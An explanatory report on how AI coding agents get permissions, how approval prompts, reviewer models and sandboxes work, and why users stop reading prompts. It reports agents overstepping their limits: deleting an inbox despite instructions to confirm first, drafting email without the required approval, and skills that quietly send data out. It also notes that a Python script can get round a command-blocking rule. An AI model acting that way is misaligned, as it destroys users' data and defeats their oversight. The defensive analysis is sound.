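# Why people give AI agents broad access to their systems, and how failures change their trust

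## How an AI agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A chatbot can only offer advice about a crowded folder, but an agent can open the folder and delete its contents. An agent's permissions determine what it is technically able and allowed to do, such as read, write, delete, send, spend money or run commands. People now give agents access to their source code, their email and their employers' databases, often with far wider permissions than the task needs. Some users choose to do this, while others accept a default, get tired of clicking through permission requests, or believe in a limit that is not in force. If the agent then destroys something the user wanted to keep, the loss can change how much they trust agents, what they delegate to them and whom they blame.

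### From a request to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, both used by software developers. The program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and inputs to fill in. When the model writes a call to a tool, such as "run a command" with the command filled in, the program carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes its next step, and this repeats until the task is done.

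Many tools come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a program discover what tools a service offers and call them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does. But every call passes through software before it takes effect, and that software can inspect the call and forward it, hold it or refuse it.

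### One deletion, layer by layer

UT Austin teaches agent permissions as two questions about what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. Real products handle these with several overlapping layers, and a hypothetical case shows how differently the layers behave.

Ana, a doctoral student, starts a coding agent in her thesis folder and types "clean up old files". The folder holds hundreds of temporary files and a subfolder, `interviews_2023`, with the only copy of her recordings. The model lists the contents, finds that nothing in `interviews_2023` has changed for years, and writes a call to `rm -r interviews_2023`, which would delete the subfolder and everything in it without moving them to the trash.

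Written instructions might have kept the model from proposing this. Claude Code reads a file of standing notes, CLAUDE.md, and Ana's could include a line telling it never to delete recordings. The model may well follow that line, but no software enforces it. According to Anthropic, instructions affect what the model tries to do, not what Claude Code allows. Limits typed into the chat can also disappear in a long session, when the program condenses earlier messages to save space, so Anthropic tells users who want a guarantee to write a rule instead. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting the researcher's inbox anyway.

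If the model writes the call anyway, Claude Code checks it against Ana's standing rules, each of which blocks a class of actions, requires her approval for them, or allows them. It checks the blocking rules first, then those that require approval, then those that allow, and applies the first match, so a broad block overrides a narrower allowance. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, whatever the model was trying to do. A rule blocking `rm` would save the recordings here. But the rule matches the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that it covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around `rm` itself. The rule would have missed the same deletion inside a short Python script.

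If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the mode. In Manual mode, Ana sees a permission prompt with the command and a short description, and nothing runs until she answers. She has to decide whether to allow the command, which doesn't show that no other copy of the recordings exists. In "accept edits" mode, Claude Code automatically approves `rm` anywhere inside the working folder, so the recordings are deleted before she has read anything. I doubt that everyone who picks a mode with that name expects it to cover deletion.

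Some products use a second model, instead of the user, to approve or block an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, now the starting mode for terminal sessions, has a default list of things to block that includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. That should cover Ana's recordings. Codex's optional reviewer would not check the deletion, because OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says it reviews only actions that already need approval, and under the default settings a deletion inside the working folder does not. Software enforces the reviewer's decision, but the decision comes from a model, which can make mistakes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its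 task, including cases of irreversible operations. Its authors do not expect systems of this type to give firm guarantees.

An approved command may still run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the command can reach. The operating system enforces those limits however the command is worded, so they apply to the Python script that got past Ana's rule as well as to `rm`. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands change files only in the working folder and its subfolders. This protects the rest of Ana's computer but not the recordings, which are in that folder. One of the two sandbox modes approves sandboxed commands automatically, so turning the sandbox on could remove the prompt where she would have said no. The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file tools, and Anthropic has documented that, by default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands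 without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start.

Codex keeps a project's version history read-only, so users should be able to undo some damage inside the folder by restoring earlier saved versions. OpenAI recommends read-only access for folders that have no version history.

Last, the operating system runs its ordinary check of whether the account may delete the folder. The agent runs under Ana's account, which has that permission, so the check passes. If the agent had run under a separate account that could only read the recordings, the deletion would have failed even if every other layer had allowed it.

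### Access that nobody chose

The agent could delete Ana's interviews because it inherited her account's permissions, which let it do nearly everything she can do on the machine. She never decided that an agent should be able to delete them.

Online services produce a similar result through access tokens. A token is a string of characters that a service issues once the user has consented. Under OAuth, the usual standard, a program that holds the token can act within the token's "scope". Gmail's scopes run from reading messages to permanently deleting all of them, and Google advises developers to choose the narrowest one that works. Gmail has no scope limited to newsletters more than a year old, so an agent that moves those to the trash needs a scope that also lets it read the whole mailbox and send mail in the user's name. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the problem to the design of the standard,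 in which a scope attaches to a kind of operation rather than to the particular thing the user wanted, and the server cannot distinguish between actions that the scope permits.

Tool developers also contribute to overly broad access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a file tool that can read and write to the entire home directory when it needs only one project folder. It also describes how permissions accumulate when new scopes are requested for new features but nobody withdraws the old ones when features are removed.

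When Claude Code asks for permission, it often offers two ways to agree, "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again". For shell commands, the second answer becomes a rule for every later session in the same project. Such a rule can allow more than it seems to. Anthropic gives the example of `devbox run`, which runs other commands in a prepared environment. A rule that allows `devbox run` with any ending also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the current folder. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which comes close to allowing anything. They attribute this to frustration with constant requests, which is related to approval fatigue, the decline in users' attention as prompts accumulate.

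Revoking access can be harder than granting it. ChatGPT offers some personal accounts an "Always allow" button for connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing this setting later does not revoke the access the user granted at the connected service. The user has to disconnect the account to do that.

### Least privilege

Security engineers have had a principle against granting broad access since the 1970s. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder held that every program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Wu, Wang and colleagues, *SkillScope*, 2026). Organisations rarely followed this principle even before AI agents came into use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts and programs used 1% of their permissions,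 and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Agents make the principle harder to apply because people value them for handling steps that nobody listed beforehand. A developer who does not know which tools a task will require is tempted to supply all of them at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limiting which tools an agent has is not enough without also limiting when it may use each one, on which file or recipient, how much data comes back to the model, and what the agent may pass on to a helper agent. In Ana's case, the limit on which files the agent could delete mattered most. Her request required deletion, and a setting that only allowed or blocked deletion could not have distinguished the temporary files from the interviews.

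Wu and colleagues define an action as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. They applied this definition to "skills", downloadable bundles of instructions and code that extend an agent. One skill was advertised as a way to chart a user's hours of concentrated work from local records. Its instructions also directed the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram and to collect the computer's identifiers and command history. Their automated analysis confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, nearly one in ten. Because the analysis used software-generated test requests, the count measures how many skills can take excessive actions under plausible requests, not how often users have been harmed.

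Agents also often fail to use narrower options when they have them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have worked.

### How products ask

The broadest comparison of permission designs is *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a July 2026 survey by Michael and Roesner. They reviewed 21 proposed systems, most of them academic, that let individual users set limits, and tried five commercial agents in late May and early June. The proposals had three aims: little work for the user, mathematically precise rules, and enforcement by fixed program logic or the user's own decision instead of a model's judgement. Every proposal addressed at least one aim, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission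 later.

Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents by setting up new accounts, granting a few permissions, giving each agent tasks such as drafting an email, and then trying to revoke the permissions.

| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking |
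| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to a folder, including deletion, on request | Old sessions kept the access, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Approval of each action | Users could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | The agent opened Gmail without asking for permission |
| Codex (desktop) | Prompts by default, with optional review by a model | The review setting covered all tools in a session or none |

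Michael and Roesner conclude that the products push users towards one of two extremes, either frequent interruption or an automatic reviewer that they can barely see or control. The email draft is the most troubling result, because a user who has selected "Needs approval" would reasonably expect Claude to ask first. The researchers reproduced it on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic. All five products are closed-source, so the researchers could observe only behaviour. An unsent draft is a mild consequence, but the software did not reliably apply the limit that the user had selected.

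Part of the table is already out of date. OpenAI now describes settings for ChatGPT's connected apps that range from "Always ask" through "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", although the standard account-wide menu doesn't include the last one. Anthropic's browser agent has a similar range. The user can approve each action, have a model review actions, or let them run without review.

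### Trust, reliance, calibration and oversight

People choose among these settings, and respond to prompts, partly based on what they expect of the agent. Trust is a person's expectation that the agent will serve their goals when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is what the person does, such as delegating, approving or leaving work unchecked. Trust and reliance do not always match. Ana may have little trust in the agent and still click "Yes" on the fortieth prompt because it is late and she wants to go home.

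Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an agent matches its reliability at a given task. A month of renaming files without error is good evidence that the agent can rename files, but fairly weak evidence that it can tell an old file from an unwanted one. Oversight is everything a person does to limit, watch, stop or check an agent before, during or after its work. It includes Ana's answer to a prompt, a rule she wrote the week before, and a look through the folder once the agent has finished.

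## What theories of trust and attention predict

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists and engineers studied how people hand over work to other people and to machines, first among managers, pilots and control-room operators and later among people browsing the web. Their theories explain in different ways why someone like Ana might stop reading permission prompts. She may have come to trust the agent, she may no longer take in what the prompts contain, or she may have decided they aren't worth her time.

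### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. Under this widely used definition, trusting is separate from taking a risk. A supervisor may be willing to leave a major account to an employee, but takes no risk until the employee has the account.

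Mayer and colleagues traced this willingness to three qualities that a person sees in the other party. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do the person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a mentor may be expert and honest but have no special attachment to a junior colleague, who might then hesitate to admit a mistake.

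The person weighs their trust against the risk they see in the situation, and goes ahead only if the trust is greater. Ana might let an agent delete temporary files but keep it away from her recordings, without changing her opinion of the agent. The outcome then affects how she rates its ability, benevolence and integrity the next time. If people treat agents this way, they should grant wider access after a run of good results and narrow it after a bad one.

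Mayer and colleagues argued that a strong control system can keep trust from developing, because people may attribute good behaviour to the controls. Similarly, if an agent does no damage during a month in a sandbox, the sandbox may be the reason, in which case the month is a poor guide to what would happen without it.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, and their definition covers only a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Whether an AI agent qualifies is debatable, but the distinction between ability and integrity still applies well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, link ability to the quality of an agent's output and integrity to whether it stays within what the user authorised. They had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and send messages. After each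 task, the students rated from 1 to 5 their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

Trust dropped most sharply, to an average of 3.10, when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. Students' wish to approve the agent's actions was also strongest for this task, at 4.65. Checking whether an assignment was ready to hand in carried higher stakes but did not have the same effect. Students also regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. The sample was small, the documents were mock-ups, and only one task had the agent send something to another person. Still, the results suggest that people may want to approve some of an agent's steps even when it does the task well.

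### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, adapted theories like this one to machines. It too separates trust from reliance, and it lists workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation as other influences on reliance. A shortage of time can also prevent people from acting on their trust. A user's settings are therefore weak evidence of how much they trust an agent.

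Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Ana may have plenty of evidence about how her coding agent performs on code, but she probably knows little about how it decides that a file is old, and sorting interview recordings is not what a coding tool is mainly built to do.

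Trust between people often starts with reliability and only later becomes faith, but trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators read a description of an automated system's purpose and had a high level of trust in that purpose from the start. An AI company's description of its product could have a similar effect, which would help explain why some people grant an agent broad access on the first day, before they have seen how it performs.

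Good calibration means avoiding both overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust, where trust is lower than the machine's abilities justify. Lee and See add that trust varies in functional specificity, which is how much a person's trust differs between a system's functions. Someone with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole system. The students in the OpenClaw experiment showed some functional specificity, since their trust varied from task to task.

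Lee and See's model also contains a feedback loop that can reinforce either too little trust or too much. People who distrust a machine tend not to use it, so they never see the evidence that might change their minds. This applies especially to automation that carries out actions, because people can observe it at work only by relying on it. People who trust a machine highly may check it less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional errors. Small differences in initial trust can therefore lead one person to fully manual control and another to fully automatic control. For agents, this would mean that one user reads everything and eventually gives up on the tool, while another turns on auto-approve and misses the small errors that could have served as a warning.

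### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

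According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often produce them by ignoring the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Permission prompts can have the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 20,000 would do harm. An agent that asks permission for everything would then interrupt its user for 19,999 harmless requests for every harmful one.

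Screening the requests helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. If one in 20,000 requests is harmful, a filter that flags 95% of harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones would flag about 201 of the 20,000, and about 200 of those would be false alarms. Users who learn to ignore the prompts have some reason to, since most of the prompts they have seen were false alarms. But ignoring the prompts (disuse) also means relying on the agent without checking it (misuse).

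Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effects on human performance. Such automation tends to leave people with whatever work it does not cover. Approving an agent's actions can be such a leftover task, since the agent plans the work and writes the commands, and nothing else remains for the user to do.

### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

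Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described this leftover role in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. An operator who used to control a process by hand now watches a computer control it and has to notice if something goes wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators also monitor poorly once a system has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A click on "Yes" likewise shows that the user answered the prompt, but not that they read it.

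Someone who only watches also knows less about the current state of the work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A user who comes back from lunch to a request to approve a command at step forty of a task hasn't had that time. They may be able to see what the command does by reading it for a few seconds, but not whether it makes sense at that point.

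Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions faster than people can and takes more into account, they cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions seem broadly acceptable. Ironically, people who supervise the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most training. If the same holds for agents, users of a very reliable agent would see fewer bad actions but miss a larger share of them.

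Researchers call this kind of lapse in monitoring complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A developer who writes code while an agent runs, or who supervises several agents, should therefore miss more than one who only watches a single agent.

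People with a trusting attitude towards automation don't always monitor it poorly, although the term "complacency" can suggest gullibility. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that compared people by their scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. One experiment doesn't establish that trusting people are better monitors, but it is a good reason not to infer how closely someone watches an agent from how much they say they trust it.

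### Repeated warnings

Complacency can arise without any warnings, whereas habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. Habituation could produce approval fatigue even in a user who has never come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which repeated exposure to security messages reduced people's attention to them. It also cites studies of Android permissions that found both limited attention and limited comprehension. A user who doesn't understand a request may make a poor decision however carefully they read it. A rest or a new design might restore their attention, but wouldn't teach them what the command does.

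Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used data that Firefox and Chrome had collected on more than 25 million real warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which concern the secure connections that websites use for passwords and payments, and 70.2% of Chrome's. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that either users were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones and possibly causing fatigue.

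Clickthrough rates ranging from 10% to 70% are hard to reconcile with the idea that people inevitably ignore security messages. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can be effective in practice. The rates don't show why some warnings were much more effective than others, because the warnings differed in design, in the danger they described and in who saw them. Clicking through also doesn't prove inattention, since a user may read a warning and decide that it is wrong.

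In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues looked for such reasons in how people responded to Chrome's malware warnings, which users clicked through a fifth of the time on average. They found that users consistently heeded warnings about websites they had not visited before. Habituation to the warning alone would not explain that pattern. Some people who proceed to a familiar site probably trust the site more than the warning. A developer might likewise approve a command because it comes from an agent that has been right all week.

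Users probably stop paying attention to permission prompts sooner than to browser warnings. Malware warnings appear occasionally and are meant to deter the user from continuing. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in one session, usually for something the user wants done, and work stops until the user approves.

### When reading a prompt is worth the time

Skipping a prompt can also be a sensible use of time. Let *p* be the chance that a request would cause harm, *d* the chance that reading the prompt would catch it, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the time it takes to read. On average, reading pays if

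*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 20,000 is harmful, reading catches half of the harmful ones, and reading takes 8 seconds. If a harmful request would lose the user 40 hours of work, or 144,000 seconds, reading saves an average of 3.6 seconds per request. That is less than the 8 seconds it takes, so the user is better off not reading the prompt. If the loss would be 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, reading saves an average of 180 seconds and is well worth it. The break-even point is a loss of about 89 hours.

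Reading 20,000 prompts at 8 seconds each takes about 44 hours. On average, those prompts include one harmful request, which the user has an even chance of catching. Reading them all therefore saves an average of 20 hours if the loss is 40 hours, and 1,000 hours if the loss is 2,000. Ana's recordings may be impossible to replace, in which case *L* is the time she would give up to avoid losing them.

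Whether reading is worthwhile depends heavily on *d*. If a prompt shows a command without showing what would be lost, reading may catch very few mistakes. With a loss of 2,000 hours, reading stops being worthwhile once *d* falls below about 2%. Some users may therefore be right that reading a particular prompt is pointless, even when a great deal is at stake. A backup, a narrower permission or a clearer prompt would help them more than concentrating harder.

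The user's ability to recognise risky requests at a glance also matters. Suppose that all the danger lies in the 1% of requests that delete something. The chance of harm among those is then one in 200, and reading one saves 360 seconds on average, even if the loss is only 40 hours. Someone who skims routine requests and stops at deletions would be using their time well. This works only if the deletion is visible, and a Python script can hide one.

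The formula also does not determine whose losses count. If an agent deletes a company's database, the developer who approved the command may lose a day, while the company and its customers lose weeks. A developer who considers only their own time could reasonably skip a prompt that the company would want them to read.

### What a clean record shows

Users don't know the true value of *p*, and have to estimate it from experience. Suppose that Ana begins with no idea how often an agent fails, and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Her best estimate after watching the agent is then

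(failures + 1) / (actions + 2)

In another invented record, the agent completes 500 actions without a failure, and she estimates the chance that the next one fails at 1/502, or about 0.2%. If it does fail, her estimate nearly doubles to 2/503, or about 0.4%, but she should still expect more than 99% of actions to go well. If she then withdraws all access, something other than the failure count must explain her decision. The loss may have been severe, or the failure may have changed her view of how the agent works. She may also be showing algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid software after seeing it make a mistake.

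Ana's best estimate of the failure rate is still quite uncertain. After 500 clean actions, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%, or one in 168. That limit is about 120 times the rate of one in 20,000 in the earlier example. She would need roughly 60,000 clean actions to lower the limit to that rate, which would take 600 days at 100 actions a day.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a safe agent from a more dangerous one. An agent that causes a disaster once in 20,000 actions has a 98% chance of completing 500 without one. An agent ten times as likely to cause one still has a 78% chance, so Ana would probably see no disaster with either.

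These figures favor the agent because they assume that every action carries the same risk. If the 500 actions were mostly renaming files and running tests, they are even weaker evidence about deletion. Users can learn fairly quickly from experience whether an agent makes frequent small errors, and trust based on that experience may be well founded. But careful reading is most valuable when losses are rare and severe, and an ordinary user's record provides little evidence of how likely those losses are.

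### Three explanations to test

These theories suggest three explanations for why people give agents more access over time, or approve requests without checking them. Trust may grow with each success, attention may decline, or prompts may take more time than they seem to be worth. All three can be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If trust is the cause | If worn-out attention is the cause | If the cost in time is the cause |
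|---|---|---|---|
| A new user | Access starts narrow and widens with success | Careful reading gives way to quick approval | The user skips low-stakes prompts from the start |
| A harmful request among routine ones | The user approves it if the agent has done similar work well | The user misses it, even if the loss would be large | The user catches it if the loss would be large and the danger is easy to see |
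| Fewer prompts for the same work | Little changes | The user reads the remaining prompts more carefully | The user has less reason to turn on auto-approve |
| A failure | Access narrows | The user reads carefully for a while, then lapses | Access narrows if the user now expects more frequent or larger losses |

Researchers can test several of these predictions by planting a harmful request early for some people and late for others, or by varying how much people stand to lose. Asking people how much they trust the agent also helps, because trust alone can't easily explain why someone who reports little trust leaves auto-approve on.

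Usage records are harder to interpret. If experienced users approve more, they may have learned that the agent is reliable, stopped reading, or found a faster way to work. Users who disliked the agent may also have quit, leaving only the more trusting ones in the data, and the agent may have improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, which could reflect learned trust, inattention, a faster way of working, or careful users whose agent rarely asks for anything unreasonable.

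Product designers face the same ambiguity when they decide how to use past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If Ana chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" because she is tired, the rule will still apply the next morning, when she might have read the request and refused.

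## What usage records show about approval

Most published data on how people answer permission prompts comes from Anthropic, and nearly all of it concerns one product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported four trends. A "turn" here starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

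| Measure | From | To | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with about 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |
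| Human interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025, Anthropic staff only |

The growth in long turns was at the 99.9th percentile, which describes one turn in a thousand, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

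### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, attributes the figure to telemetry, the usage data the program sends to the company. It adds that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. The rate alone doesn't show how many prompts people read.

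Suppose a user refuses only the prompts that they read and that deserve refusal, and approves the rest. Their refusal rate is then *r* × *h*, where *r* is the share of prompts they read and *h* is the share that deserves refusal. A 7% refusal rate could come from someone who reads every prompt when 7% deserve refusal, or from someone who reads half of them when 14% do. The average could also hide large differences between users. If one user in ten refused 70% of their prompts and everyone else refused none, the overall approval rate would still be 93%, assuming they all saw the same number of prompts.

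OpenAI's data suggests that *h* may be small. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval to go beyond it. The reviewing model approved 713. Fatigue can't explain this 99% approval rate, because a model doesn't get tired of prompts. If the share of dangerous requests in Claude Code is also near 1%, then people who refuse 7% of requests must often have other reasons, such as thinking the agent has picked the wrong approach.

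The comparison is loose because the products require approval for different actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Claude Code typically prompts for each shell command, whereas Codex prompts only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. If one product prompts for a greater number of harmless actions, equally careful users will approve a larger share of its prompts.

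Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they considered the agent's request before answering. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands, not their effects on files.

By August, the approval rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code can present before it starts. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

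The contrast shows that these users are willing to say no. But people expect to revise plans, so someone could read a plan and a request to run a test suite with equal care and still reject far more plans. Other records also suggest that people concentrate on planning. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the step that ends Claude Code's planning phase made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users may be tired of prompts, or they may be spending their time where they can contribute more.

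The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is harder to dismiss, because refusals fell by more than half. Users tend to write standing rules for commands they would have approved anyway, so one might expect a higher refusal rate on the remaining prompts. The fall could be due to fatigue, better models, or a change in who still sees prompts, since people who have written broad rules or switched to another mode no longer answer many of them.

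### Auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March for people who were tired of approval prompts. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review. A reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that favours blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it towards approval. A separate check warns the agent if a web page or file it has read seems to contain planted instructions.

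When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case that Anthropic designed the reviewer to stop, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. The request was too vague to authorise a deletion that the user might not be able to undo.

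In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, though much better for someone who has turned prompts off.

Many people had turned off approval prompts, at least in part. The August figures show that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs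 such as Python that allow nearly as much. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of users with a rule. About 48% of active users had a very broad rule if the percentages cover all of them, and about 24% did if they cover only users with a rule.

Some companies had already looked for ways to automate only some approvals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a filter built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. It approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person.

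Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans in August. It based part of its case on real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The comparison is far from fair, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. The sample also left out sessions the safety systems had not flagged, and a model graded the harm. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation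 of Anthropic's security results.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic said the rise in auto-approve from 20% of sessions to over 40% suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". It also said that some people may have wanted auto-approve from the beginning but taken a while to set it up, because Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time. Anthropic's chart shows a steady climb on a logarithmic scale, which means that auto-approve use rose fastest per session early on. That roughly fits people discovering a setting, though early trust could produce the same curve.

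In August the default changed to auto mode, so new users' first sessions can help show why people give up manual approval. Many should switch back to manual approval if they need to trust an agent first, and few should if they mostly keep whatever setting they are given. Auto mode still has a reviewer, so staying in it takes less trust than full auto-approve did.

Another problem with the data is that Anthropic's most experienced users are clearly unusual. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, weekends and holidays included. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the median user in its sample of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, ran two sessions in one week of June 2026, and a user at the 90th percentile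 ran eight. At eight a week, 750 sessions would take nearly two years, although the two products may count sessions differently.

The whole rise could occur without anyone changing their habits if people who auto-approve are more likely to become heavy users. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always use auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, auto-approve goes from 20% of sessions to 40%. For any group of new users, that increase would require auto-approvers to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. Some of the others might leave because they were dissatisfied, and some might run fewer sessions a day because they have to answer prompts.

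Anthropic's June study gives some indirect support to the idea that struggling users drop out. Users whom the company's classifier rated as novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Abandoning a session isn't the same as giving up the product, but people who do it often are probably less likely to reach their 750th session. Following the same users from their first session would be much more informative than averaging whoever has reached each session count.

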